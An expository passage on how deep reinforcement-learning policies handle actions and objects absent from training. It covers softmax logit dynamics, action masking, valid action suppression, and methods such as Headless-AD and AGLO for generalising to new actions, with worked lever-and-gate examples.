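# How deep reinforcement-learning policies handle actions and objects absent from training

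## How a policy is trained and what counts as a new action or object

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, usually for an agent in a video game or maze, or for a simulated robot. The network can score highly in the environment where it was trained and still do badly after a small change, such as an added button, an unfamiliar object in the room or an open door that used to stay shut. Often the agent carries on as before. Several different faults can cause this behaviour, and some vocabulary is needed to distinguish them.

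### States, actions and returns

At each step, the environment is in some state $s$. The agent (the program that acts) receives an observation of that state and picks an action $a$, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the function that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions. The observation can differ from the state; for example, an agent in a maze may see only the corridor ahead. Where the difference does not matter, most authors write $s$ for both.

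Suppose an agent starts on one side of a room laid out in squares. It can step up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal square on the other side, which ends the episode (one run of the task). A wall stands in the way, and reaching the goal by walking around it takes 17 steps. A lever is then added near the start. Pulling it opens a gate in the wall, which shortens the trip to 15 steps, including the pull.

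Whether the lever is worth pulling depends on how the return counts time. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through these same distances. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ to an agent that needs 15 steps and $0.99^{17} = 0.84$ to one that needs 17, so pulling the lever raises the return by only about 0.02. With $\gamma = 1$ and no penalty for time, both routes return exactly 1. Ignoring the lever therefore counts as a failure only where pulling it would have raised the return.

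### From scores to probabilities

The network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each action a raw score, the logit $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates this with four actions whose logits all equal 1.0, so each has a probability of 0.25. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An action whose logit is 10 below the highest can still be chosen, with a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000, but an action without a logit can never be chosen.

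Training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to raise the expected return $J$. One large family of methods does so by following the policy gradient. In a condensed form of the notation that Huang and Ontañón use, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

- $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected return fastest.
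- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over trajectories, the sequences of states, actions and rewards that the current policy itself produces.
- The sum runs over the steps $t$ of an episode.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change of weights that makes $a_t$, the action the agent actually took, more probable in the state $s_t$ where it took it.
- $G_t$ is the return from that step on, and it sets the size and the sign of the change.

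*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a return of +1 makes the policy more likely to repeat the action it took in a given state, and a return of −1 makes it less likely.

### What the training signal leaves out

Every $s_t$ and $a_t$ in the formula comes from the agent's own episodes. A pull that the agent never tried adds no term to the sum, and neither does a room that it never entered. Supervised learning, the kind that trains image classifiers, is different in this respect, because there each example comes with the right answer attached. A reward only grades the action taken. It carries no information about whether some other action would have done better. (Methods that estimate the value of each action, and then choose the highest, have the same limit: their estimates also come from actions that somebody took.)

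Still, the logits of untried actions do not stay put. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the change that one experience calls for in each logit. Write $P_c$ for the probability of the chosen action, $P_o$ for that of any other action, $\eta$ for the learning rate, and $A$ for the advantage, which measures how much better the choice turned out than the policy's average from that state. Then

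$$\Delta z_c = \eta(1-P_c)A, \qquad \Delta z_o = -\eta P_o A$$

Suppose the agent steps right, an action with probability 0.6, and the advantage is +1. The logit for "right" should rise by $0.4\eta$. If the pull had a probability of 0.01, its logit should fall by $0.01\eta$. That fall depends on the pull's probability and the advantage of stepping right, but not on the reward the pull would have earned. Because the agent samples actions according to their probabilities, a less likely pull also gives it fewer chances to discover that pulling earns a reward.

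Similarly, updates carry no direct signal for states the agent never visits, as Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. The policy's behaviour in those states changes only because the same weights serve both visited and unvisited states. A network facing an unfamiliar room therefore already has preferences, formed as a by-product of training on other rooms, and they may be reasonable or badly wrong.

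### Affordances and zero-shot tests

Gibson (1977) used the word "affordance" for a possibility of action that an environment offers to a particular creature. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, formalized this idea for reinforcement learning. They give each action an intent, which is the distribution of next states the action is supposed to produce. A state affords the action if the actual distribution of next states is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the intended one, where the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the intent of pulling a lever is to open a gate. If the lever sticks one time in ten, the distance is 0.1, so a state beside the lever affords the pull when $\epsilon$ is at least 0.1. In the middle of the floor, where a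 pull leaves the gate shut, the distance is 1.

This definition does not depend on reward. In an example from Khetarpal and colleagues, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should go to sleep soon and might get a negative reward for drinking it. Similarly, Zabounidis and colleagues call a single action valid when its preconditions hold and it causes no catastrophe, although many valid actions are poor choices.

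The term "affordance" covers actions, objects and routes, such as the lever and the gap behind the gate. An affordance is unreinforced if using it never earned reward in training, because the training environment lacked it, blocked it or made it useless.

To find out how a policy handles an action or object absent from training, researchers usually run a zero-shot test, in which they freeze the policy's weights and put it in a changed environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rules out any further training in the test environments and any data from them, and *Explore-Go* (2024) likewise excludes fine-tuning and any period of adaptation. The survey does allow policies that take in the whole history of an episode, for instance through a recurrent network, so a policy's behaviour can still change while its weights stay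 fixed. Such a policy could in principle try an unfamiliar lever, register that a gate opened, and use that information for the rest of the episode. A policy that receives only the current frame may react to the open gate but has no record of what opened it.

Kirk and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of test environment. Some come from the same distribution as the training environments. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range that the same generator can produce, so the test levels arrange familiar elements in new layouts. Other test environments come from a different distribution, as when a lever is added to a game that never had one. The policy then receives out-of-distribution inputs, which are observations that the training environments would never or hardly ever produce. *Smaller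 Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes some test error in this situation to new starting conditions, which lead the agent into states that it rarely or never visited in training and for which its estimates are poor. The problem can also appear a step later. An agent may pull the lever without difficulty and then face an open gate, which it never saw in training.

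### Five ways for a lever to be new

What an unused lever reveals about a policy depends on what training did with levers and with pulling.

- The network has no output for pulling. It learned with four logits, one per direction, and the designers added the pull to the game afterwards. Softmax shares out all the probability among the four directions, so the agent cannot pull, however well the network might tell a lever from a wall. The framework of Kirk and colleagues leaves this case out, since it lets everything about the environment vary except the set of actions.
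- The output exists, but an action mask blocked it. An action mask is a rule outside the network that sets the probability of disallowed actions to practically zero, typically by overwriting their logits with a huge negative number such as $-10^8$. When Huang and Ontañón mask one of their four equal actions, the other three go to 0.33 each. In the room with the lever, the mask covered the pull throughout training and comes off for the test, and the network's own score for pulling then counts for the first time.
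- The pull was available but useless. A lever stood in the training room, connected to nothing, and each pull wasted a step. The agent tried it in early episodes, and training made pulls rare. At the test the lever works, and it looks the same as ever.
- The lever is a new kind of object. Training had no levers, but it did have a general "interact" action, which the agent used to open chests for reward. The network has had plenty of practice with the output and none with the sight that should now trigger it.
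- The lever is familiar, but it has moved or has a new use. In training it always stood by the left wall and opened the gate; now it stands by the right wall. Or it used to ring a bell that paid a reward, and now it opens the gate instead.

Experiments do not always separate new objects from new actions, since a new object often comes with a new action. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. If a network has no output for pulling, training it to recognise levers will not enable it to pull one. Adding that output will not help either if the network still treats the lever as part of the wall.

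The lever that was useless in training is the hardest case to judge. The policy correctly learned that pulling it wastes time, and the image of the room doesn't show that someone has since connected it to the gate. A frozen policy that walks past the lever is applying a lesson that no longer holds. This is a defect only if the policy should have explored by trying the lever again, and ordinary training for a high return may never have rewarded exploration at test time.

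### Ignoring, mishandling and using

The policy ignores the lever if it behaves as it would with bare floor in that square. It mishandles the lever if the lever changes its behaviour without producing the benefit. For example, the agent might bump into the lever, pull it repeatedly until time runs out, or open the gate and then walk around the wall anyway. The policy uses the lever if the agent pulls it and then goes through the gate.

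Scores alone don't distinguish these agents well. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent that uses the lever scores 0.86, the one that ignores it scores 0.84, and the one that opens the gate but still takes the long way needs 18 steps and scores 0.83. The agent that pulls the lever until the episode ends scores 0. An experimenter therefore has to record what the agent does as well as its score.

An agent can also pull by chance. If it picks uniformly among five actions, it pulls one time in five wherever it stands, so a single pull is weak evidence of use. It makes sense to compare an agent's score with the random floor, which is the score of an agent choosing uniformly at random on the same levels. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn that a policy that acts at random in both training and testing is likely to have a generalisation gap (the difference between its training and test returns) of zero.

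### Two readings of an unused lever

If a frozen policy takes its 17 steps past a working lever, it may be indifferent to the lever or unable to use it. An indifferent policy could pull the lever, but its behaviour does not respond to what pulling would gain, and would not respond if the gain were much larger. Inability, which much of the literature calls brittleness, may arise because the network cannot distinguish the lever from its surroundings, has no way to output a pull, or has learned nothing that connects the pull with the gate. Indifference and inability look identical on a recording of the episode, so telling them apart takes experiments that vary the gain and separately check that the policy can perceive and operate the lever. The difference matters a lot for safety because designers could leave an option in place and expect a truly indifferent policy not to use it. If the policy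 merely lacks the ability, a larger network or more varied training rooms may supply it, and the next version would then pull the lever.

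## Adding actions after training

A network that learned with only the four directions cannot pull a lever that designers add later, because its last layer computes each logit from a separate row of weights:

$$z_a = w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$$

Here $h(s)$ is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the observation, and $w_a$ and $b_a$ are weights used only for action $a$. The network has no such weights for pulling. When Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, tried to give trained maze agents more outputs, the saved networks failed to load.

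An engineer can add a fifth row, but someone then has to choose the numbers in it. Suppose the four old logits are 3, 1, 0 and −1. A row of zeros gives the pull a logit of 0, which softmax turns into a probability of about 4%, and it does so beside the lever and in the far corner alike, wherever the other logits take those values. A row of random numbers makes the probability vary from place to place for no good reason. Either way, how often the agent pulls depends on the engineer's choice of numbers and on nothing that the network learned about levers. (An output that sat behind an action mask during training is a different case, because training can still shift its logit.)

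Assigning new actions to a policy's existing outputs also fails. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) tested Algorithm Distillation, a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) that picks its next action from a long record of earlier play. They trained it with 50 actions in a grid world. Its success rate dropped when they replaced those actions with 50 different ones, and also when they only shuffled the original 50 so that each output triggered a different movement. Training on shuffled action sets did not fix this.

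### A button without a label

Suppose the network has a working output for a new button, but its input doesn't indicate what the button does. In one world, pressing it opens a door and earns +1, while in another it ends the episode with −1. Not pressing it earns 0 in both.

The observations in the two worlds are identical until the first press. Since the weights are also frozen, the policy presses with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected return is $p$ in the first world, where the best possible is 1, and $-p$ in the second, where the best possible is 0. The shortfalls are therefore $1-p$ and $p$, which add up to 1 for any $p$, so the policy loses at least half a point in one of the worlds. A larger network would not help because it would receive the same uninformative input.

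Describing the button to the policy solves the problem, because the policy then gets different inputs in the two worlds. Trying the button also works if the policy can remember the outcome. The memory has to last into the next episode, because in the second world the first press ends the episode. Over ten episodes, an agent that presses once and then acts on the result scores 10 in the first world and −1 in the second, at most one point below the best possible score in each. Without a description or a memory, an agent would fall at least 5 points short of the best possible score in one of the worlds.

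Past experience could give a policy reason to press an unfamiliar button. If such buttons had opened doors nine times in ten during training, and had ended the episode otherwise, pressing the next one would earn 0.8 on average. But a policy can learn to press unfamiliar buttons only if its training keeps supplying them. Most policies train with one fixed set of actions, so their tendency to press something new is an accident of the weights. Leaving the button alone is also the best choice in the second of the two worlds, so a policy that does this can't be called defective until we specify which world it is in.

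### From recordings to choices

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, define a problem in which every action, old or new, comes with recordings of what it does. The policy has to use these recordings to choose well among new actions, with its weights frozen.

The main test bed is CREATE, a set of physics puzzles in which the agent places tools such as ramps, trampolines and cannons on a screen to steer a ball to a goal. To describe a tool, a script launches a probe ball at it 1,024 times, from various angles, positions and speeds, and records seven points of each path. These launches take place outside the puzzles and involve no reward. The recordings show, for example, that a cannon catches the ball and fires it in a fixed direction, but they contain no information about when a cannon would be useful.

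A second network, a hierarchical variational autoencoder, condenses the recordings. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short vector and is trained to rebuild the input from that vector. The variational kind produces a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single one, and training penalises it when that distribution strays far from a standard shape. The hierarchical version first averages over all 1,024 recordings to get one vector $c$ for the tool, then encodes each recording in a further vector and rebuilds the recording from both. Because all the recordings share $c$, it comes to represent what they have in common, which is the tool's general behaviour. In CREATE, $c$ has 128 entries. The autoencoder trains only on the training tools and afterwards turns the recordings of new tools into vectors of the same kind.

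The policy itself has no row of weights per action. A utility function $u$, which is a small network, takes the vector $c_i$ of one available action together with the encoded state $h(s)$ and returns a single logit:

$$z_i = u(c_i, h(s))$$

The policy applies the utility function to each available action and converts the resulting logits into probabilities with softmax. Because the same weights score every action, the number of actions can vary, and what the function learns about one ramp also applies to any tool with a similar vector. Another output gives the coordinates for placing the chosen tool.

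This design can still fail if the policy latches on to a few favourite tools. Once it overuses some actions, its training data consist mostly of those actions. Jain and colleagues took three precautions:

- They offered the policy only a random subset of the training actions in each episode. In CREATE the subset had 50 tools out of roughly a thousand, so the policy could not rely on any particular one.
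- They added an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and the bonus, weighted by a factor $\beta$, pays the policy for keeping its choices varied.
- They tested the policy during training on a separate set of validation actions and kept the version that did best there. They also used this set to choose $\beta$ and the size of the subsets. The final test used actions from neither set.

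They divided the actions of each environment into about 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing.

| Environment | Task | Actions | Description of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Cross a 9×9 grid through the one gap in a wall of lava | 1,024 fixed sequences of five moves | 1,024 runs on an empty grid |
| Recommender | Suggest products that a simulated user will click on | 10,000 products | A ready-made vector of 16 numbers |
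| CREATE | Place tools that guide a ball to a goal | 2,111 tools | 1,024 paths of a probe ball |
| Shape Stacking | Drop blocks to build a tall, stable tower | 810 shapes | 1,024 images from different viewpoints |

### How far the recordings carry

On six tasks (three CREATE puzzles and one task in each of the other environments), Jain and colleagues found that their policy did better with new actions than the alternatives they tried. One alternative was a standard policy with fixed outputs and a translation step: the policy selects a training action, and the system replaces it with the new action whose vector is most similar. This agent did well in training but poorly in the test. Two tools can have similar vectors but differ in a way that matters for the puzzle, such as the direction in which they push the ball. Another alternative, which encoded each recording separately and averaged the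 results without the shared vector, did worse on both training and test actions.

Jain and colleagues also found that policies handled new actions better when training discouraged them from relying on a few favourites. When the policy had the full set of training actions in every episode, its training scores rose, but its scores with new actions were weak on all tasks. Removing the entropy bonus usually lowered both scores. In the recommender task, however, removing it produced high training scores and a wider gap between training and test scores, because the policy had settled on certain products. A policy can therefore neglect new actions even when it has a suitable output and a good description for every action, because it could do well in training with only a few old ones.

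The new actions in these main tests were fairly similar to the training actions. In CREATE, most test tools belonged to the same classes as the training tools and differed in some parameter, usually by at least 15 degrees in angle. Jain and colleagues also tried a stricter division, training the policy with ramps, trampolines and cannons and testing it with fans, conveyor belts and funnels. The gap between training and test performance widened, but the policy still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles. In Shape Stacking, the policy performed poorly on unseen classes of shape, which Jain and colleagues attribute to the small number of classes in training. In general, performance declined gradually as the test tools became less like the training tools.

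The policy seems to be a bigger weakness than the autoencoder. Performance hardly changed when Jain and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on the test tools. The autoencoder did still misdescribe some tools. In one failed episode, the vector for a conveyor belt misrepresented its direction, so the agent acted as if the belt would carry the ball the other way.

Retraining with the new actions is the obvious alternative. On the CREATE puzzle called Push, a new policy needed about 3 million steps with the new tools to match what the frozen policy achieved immediately. A standard policy that kept its earlier layers but had a newly initialized last layer needed over 1 million. This comparison somewhat favors the frozen policy because it leaves out the 60 million steps that policy had already trained for with other tools. That earlier training is worthwhile only if the set of tools changes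 often.

Other work accepts some retraining. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2020), Chandak and colleagues have the policy choose a point in a space of action vectors so that it can adapt quickly as the set of actions grows. Sinii and colleagues point out that this method needs fine-tuning whenever new actions arrive. They describe Jain's later work with other colleagues, *Know Your Action Set* (2021), as concentrating on how the available actions relate to one another. These relations matter because the value of an action can depend on which others are available.

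### Descriptions from a handful of recordings

Collecting a thousand recordings per tool is slow and expensive outside a simulator. In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) limited the number to five, seven or nine. They state that Jain and colleagues used 45 per action, but the appendix to that earlier work lists 1,024, so the reduction may be far larger than they claim.

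The AGLO method extracts more information from each recording by comparing it with the others. It links recordings that look alike, passes information along the links, and trains the encoder to give linked recordings similar vectors and to identify which tool each recording came from. While the policy trains, AGLO also creates artificial tools by blending the vectors of two training tools in random proportions, and has the policy score the blend along with the original. The policy therefore trains on a more continuous range of vectors than the training tools alone provide.

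With five recordings per tool, AGLO got the ball to the goal in 23% of test episodes on Push and 13% on a puzzle called Navigate. Jain and colleagues' method, with the same recordings, succeeded in 3% and 2%. On a third puzzle, Obstacle, no method reached the goal with five recordings. With nine, AGLO reached it in 8% of episodes, and the older method still never did. AGLO's success rate on Push did not improve with more recordings; it was 20% with seven and 21% with nine. The invented tools made the largest difference. Without them, the success rate on Push with five recordings fell from 23% to 7%, whereas leaving out either of the encoder's two extra training signals lowered it by at most four percentage points.

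Even the best of these agents fails on more than three quarters of its attempts. Some of these failures have little to do with new tools. Alchihabi and colleagues found that the older method also stalled or became unstable on the training tools. An agent given poor descriptions may never learn the puzzle, and an experimenter who saw only the test episodes could easily mistake this for a tendency to avoid new tools.

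### Finding out by trying

Sinii and colleagues' model, Headless-AD, receives no descriptions of the actions. It has to infer what each action does by taking it and observing the result, while its weights stay frozen. Headless-AD builds on Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on the complete learning histories of other agents, from poor early play to good later play. By predicting the next action in these histories, the transformer learns to imitate the process of improvement. Its input covers many episodes, so if an action ends one episode, that information is still available in later ones.

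Headless-AD removes the final layer, which has a fixed set of outputs. Each action is instead assigned a random vector, and the model outputs a vector whose dot product with each action's vector is that action's logit. The action vectors are redrawn at every training step, so the model can't learn what an action does from its vector and must infer it from the record of which vectors led to which outcomes. The input begins with a list of the vectors of all available actions. These vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so moving the output towards one action doesn't also raise another's logit. The training objective is contrastive, rewarding outputs that point towards the correct action's vector and away from all the others.

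Sinii and colleagues first tested the model on bandits, rows of slot-machine arms that each pay out with a fixed, unknown probability. The model trained with 4 to 20 arms and was tested with up to 50. They also used Darkroom, a grid where the agent must find a hidden goal and sees only its own coordinates. Each action is a sequence of three moves, and each move is either a step in one of four directions or standing still, so there are 125 possible actions. The model trained with 50 of them, and the tests used shuffled, new and mixed sets of up to 125.

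In the table, a bandit score of 0 corresponds to random choice and 1 to Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that also generated the training histories. The Darkroom column gives the success rate averaged over all action sets.

| Version of Headless-AD | Bandit, 20 arms | Bandit, 50 arms | Darkroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| No list of available actions | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
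| Vectors not perpendicular | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Squared-error objective instead of contrastive | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The complete model performed as well with more than twice as many arms as in training. Without the list, its performance dropped sharply as the number of arms grew. The list mattered less in Darkroom, probably because the model has many episodes there to encounter every action.

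On the bandits, the squared-error version tried only 2.4 arms on average, compared with 19.3 for the complete model, and kept pulling them even though better ones were available. Both versions used the same kind of network, data and arms, but the change of training objective had removed the exploration. The squared-error version's neglect of the other arms therefore does not show what it would do if it knew their payoffs.

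Headless-AD's tendency to try different actions also came partly from how Sinii and colleagues tuned it. They chose its settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, to maximize the sum of the final score and the share of available actions that the model tried. Tuning for the score alone might have produced a model that tried fewer actions.

Even when the Darkroom actions are divided at random, a "new" action may duplicate one from training. For example, moving right, left and right again ends in the same cell as moving right and standing still twice. Sinii and colleagues therefore also ran a test in which the training actions moved the agent by zero, one or three cells and the test actions moved it by two. Performance fell slightly but stayed far above chance. The tasks are still elementary, and the set of actions never changed during a test. Keeping all the action vectors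 perpendicular also limits the number of actions to the number of entries in a vector.

An agent that learns by trial has to press a button once to find out that it ends the episode, whereas an agent that learns from descriptions can avoid this. Sinii and colleagues warn that their model might take harmful actions before learning that they are inappropriate.

### Extra directions in a maze

Hoppe and colleagues tested the case with neither descriptions nor a record of past trials. Their method, Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning, is meant for problems with enormous numbers of actions. The policy network outputs positions on a numbered scale, and the method samples whole-number options near these positions. A critic, a second network that estimates an action's return, picks the best sample. Because the policy does not score each option separately, designers can lengthen the scale without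 adding weights.

In the small version of Hoppe and colleagues' maze, the agent makes four picks per step from five options. One option does nothing, and the other four, called actuators, are pushes in evenly spaced directions. The agent moves by the sum of its picks. Each step gives a reward of −0.05, reaching the goal adds 10, and an agent that doesn't reach it within 100 steps gets a total of −4.95. The directions are arranged in order along the scale in the structured maze and randomly in the irregular one.

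In the structured maze, the trained agent earned a median reward of 9.58 over ten training runs with its original actuators. It earned 8.28 with two more actuators and −4.48 with four more, which means it almost never reached the goal. An older method, which searches the actions one coordinate at a time, earned 9.57 with the original actuators but fell to −4.45 with only two more. In the irregular maze, no method reached the goal after Hoppe and colleagues added any actuators.

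The score of 8.28 may reflect the agent's tolerance of steering errors rather than successful use of the new actions. Lengthening the scale changes what the old outputs mean. The midpoint of a scale from 0 to 4 is option 2, and the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 6 is option 3. If the directions remain evenly spaced and option 1 points to 0 degrees, an output at the midpoint stands for 90 degrees in training, 120 degrees with two extra actuators and 135 degrees with four. An agent that steers 30 degrees off course can often still reach its goal, because it corrects itself at every step. This explanation would also fit the irregular maze, where the next number on the scale can stand for any direction. Hoppe and colleagues report rewards but not which actuators the agents chose, so their results cannot show whether the explanation is correct.

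A related test kept the number of actuators the same but shuffled their directions. Every method failed in both mazes. The agents still had all the actions they needed to reach the goal, but they had no way to detect that the directions had been shuffled.

### When neglect of a new action is informative

None of these experiments quite reproduces the situation of the agent that walks past a lever. In the main tests of Jain and colleagues, and in those of Alchihabi and colleagues, every available action was new, so the agent could not fall back on familiar ones. Some tests did mix old and new actions, including the largest Darkroom set, but they measured success rates and rewards, and an agent can succeed in a mixed set while using only the actions it already knew. Darkroom is a partial exception, since Headless-AD receives random vectors for all its actions and has no obvious way to tell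 the old ones from the new. To find out whether a policy neglects new actions, an experimenter has to count how often it chooses them when they are the better option.

To use an action added after training, a policy needs an output for choosing it and some evidence of what it does. The evidence may be recordings, a trial kept in the policy's memory or, for a language model, a written description of a tool. The policy must also have been trained to act on such evidence. A policy that always had the same four actions has not learned to use descriptions, so it will not use one added at test time.

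Jain and colleagues' design could be used to test whether a policy uses the recordings that describe an unfamiliar tool. An experimenter could offer the same tool first with recordings that show it pushing the ball towards the goal, and then with recordings that show it pushing the ball away. If the policy chooses the tool equally often in both cases, it is not using the recordings, and its neglect of the tool is not evidence about whether it would pursue what the tool provides. If its choices follow the recordings for most tools but it still passes over one that they show to be useful, a missing output or missing information can no longer explain the neglect.

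## What training does to actions that were blocked or useless

If a network had an output for pulling throughout training, it has a logit for that action even if pulling never earned reward. The logit may not reflect the value of pulling, depending on why the reward never came. An action mask may have blocked pulling, in which case training did not directly adjust the logit. If the agent could pull but gained nothing by it, training pushed the logit down.

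### Zero gradient and downward pressure

Huang and Ontañón use their example of four equally likely actions to show how a mask changes the policy gradient. Every action ends the episode with a reward of 1. Suppose the agent samples the first action. The policy gradient for the four logits is then

$$[0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25]$$

If a mask blocks the third action, the gradient becomes

$$[0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33]$$

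The third entry is zero because the mask replaced that logit with a constant. Small changes to the original logit no longer affect the probabilities, so the reward carries no information about it.

The third action's logit falls by 0.25 in the first gradient because the agent sampled a different action, not because the third action was useless. The third action would also have earned 1, and sampling it would have raised its logit by 0.75. Over the four equally likely samples, these changes average to zero.

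They no longer cancel if the third action earns 0 and the others still earn 1. The average gradient is then

$$[0.0625,\; 0.0625,\; -0.1875,\; 0.0625]$$

The third entry is the action's probability times its advantage, or $0.25 \times (0 - 0.75)$. Training therefore keeps lowering the logit of a useless action, but by smaller amounts as the action becomes rare. The third entry stays at zero under a mask, whatever reward the action would have earned.

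The logit can still change when its gradient is zero, because the earlier layers, which compute $h(s)$, keep learning from the other actions. If the mask blocks pulling everywhere, the pull's own weights $w_a$ and $b_a$ keep their initial values while $h(s)$ changes, so the logit drifts for reasons unrelated to levers. If the mask blocks pulling only in some states, training in the remaining states updates $w_a$. Those updates also change the logit in the masked states, where no gradient corrects it.

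### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with the mask in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, and then evaluated them without it. The agent commands a worker and a base. It earns a reward of 1 when the worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker brings it back, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. For each action, the policy must choose the square of the unit to command, the type of action, a direction and several other details. Usually only two squares on the map hold a unit that the agent can command. During training, the mask limited the choice of unit and of attack target to valid squares. The table gives averages over four training runs.

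| Map | Squares with a valid unit | Return with mask | Return without mask | Choices of an invalid unit per episode, without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2 of 16 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 2 of 100 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 2 of 256 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 2 of 576 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

Without the mask, the agents spent much of each episode giving orders to squares where they had no unit to command. The mask had blocked these orders in training, and they were still useless in the test, so the agents' mistake was choosing them far too often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents neglect a useful option once a mask is removed.

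The number of untrained outputs can explain why removing the mask did more damage on larger maps. Suppose training raised the logit of the worker's square to 4 and left the logits of all other squares at 0. With the mask on, only the worker's and the base's squares can be chosen, and the worker's has a probability of 98%. Without the mask, every other square takes a small share, which lowers the worker's probability to 78% on the 4×4 map and 18% on the 16×16 map. Real logits would not all stay at 0, and the same calculation implies a further drop on the largest map, which did not occur.

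Huang and Ontañón read the result more favourably, since the agents still did useful work without the mask. On the 16×16 map, an agent picking squares at random would have chosen an invalid unit about 198 times in 200 steps. The mask-trained agents also did much better than agents that trained without a mask and received a penalty for each invalid action. On the three larger maps, no penalty size produced an average return above 1. With a penalty of 1 per invalid action, agents on the 4×4 map stopped making invalid choices but harvested nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that such a heavy penalty discouraged exploration.

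In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023) later replicated the experiment on the same task, training for a million steps, twice as long, and got weaker results. Without the mask, the standard mask-trained policy worked only slightly on the 4×4 map and earned nothing on the others. They point out that this kind of training optimizes the policy only with the mask in place, so the objective doesn't cover how the network behaves without it. This may also explain why the two experiments differ so much. If training leaves the blocked logits unconstrained, their final values can depend on incidental details of the setup.

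Hou and colleagues also tried two training methods that do constrain these logits. In both, the mask still determines which actions the agent tries, but the updates use the network's unmasked probabilities. The simpler method computes the ordinary policy gradient from those probabilities, so the update lowers the logits of blocked actions when an allowed action turns out better than average and raises them when it turns out worse. Agents trained this way still earned roughly 30 without the mask. The other method corrects for the masked policy having collected the data, and it did best of all without the mask.

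Researchers have run into the same problem with shields and safety filters, which check an agent's actions and block or replace the unsafe ones. A policy trained with these protections may not learn to avoid the unsafe actions itself. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with or without a shield on a competitive version of the game Snake. When tested without shields after 270,000 training episodes, the agent that had trained without one outperformed all the others, including those that had received a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a gradually falling probability, so that the agent experiences some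 bad outcomes while it can still learn from them.

### How a useless action becomes rare where it is needed

An action that was available but useless tends to cause the opposite problem. Zabounidis and colleagues show that when training lowers the action's logit in states where it is useless, the logit also falls in states where the action would be useful. They call this valid action suppression, and illustrate it with a corridor that has a staircase at the end. Along the corridor, the action "descend" does nothing and stepping right brings the agent closer to the goal, so training makes "descend" rarer. At the staircase, "descend" is the only action that leads to the goal, but the network computes its logit there with the same weights, so the logit is already lower by the time the agent first arrives.

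For an action $a$ that is useless in every visited state, the average update to its weights is

$$\Delta w_a = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_s[c(s)\,h(s)], \qquad c(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|$$

The factor $c(s)$ is larger the more often the agent tries the action and the more it loses by doing so. At a state $s^*$ that the agent has not yet visited, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z_a(s^*) = -\eta\, h(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}_s[c(s)\,h(s)]$$

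Suppose $h$ is $(1, 0)$ in the corridor and $(0.8, 0.6)$ at the staircase. The dot product is 0.8, so when training in the corridor lowers the logit of "descend" by 1 there, it also lowers the logit by 0.8 at the staircase. If $h$ were $(0, 1)$ at the staircase, training in the corridor would not change the logit at the staircase.

The theorem requires two conditions, which must hold at every update before the agent first reaches $s^*$:

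- In every visited state, the useless action is worse than the best valid action by some positive margin.
- The features $h(s^*)$ have a positive dot product with $\mathbb{E}_s[c(s)\,h(s)]$, the weighted average of the features in visited states.

Let $K$ be the total amount by which these updates have lowered the logit at $s^*$. If all $n$ actions had the same probability there at the start, then

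$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

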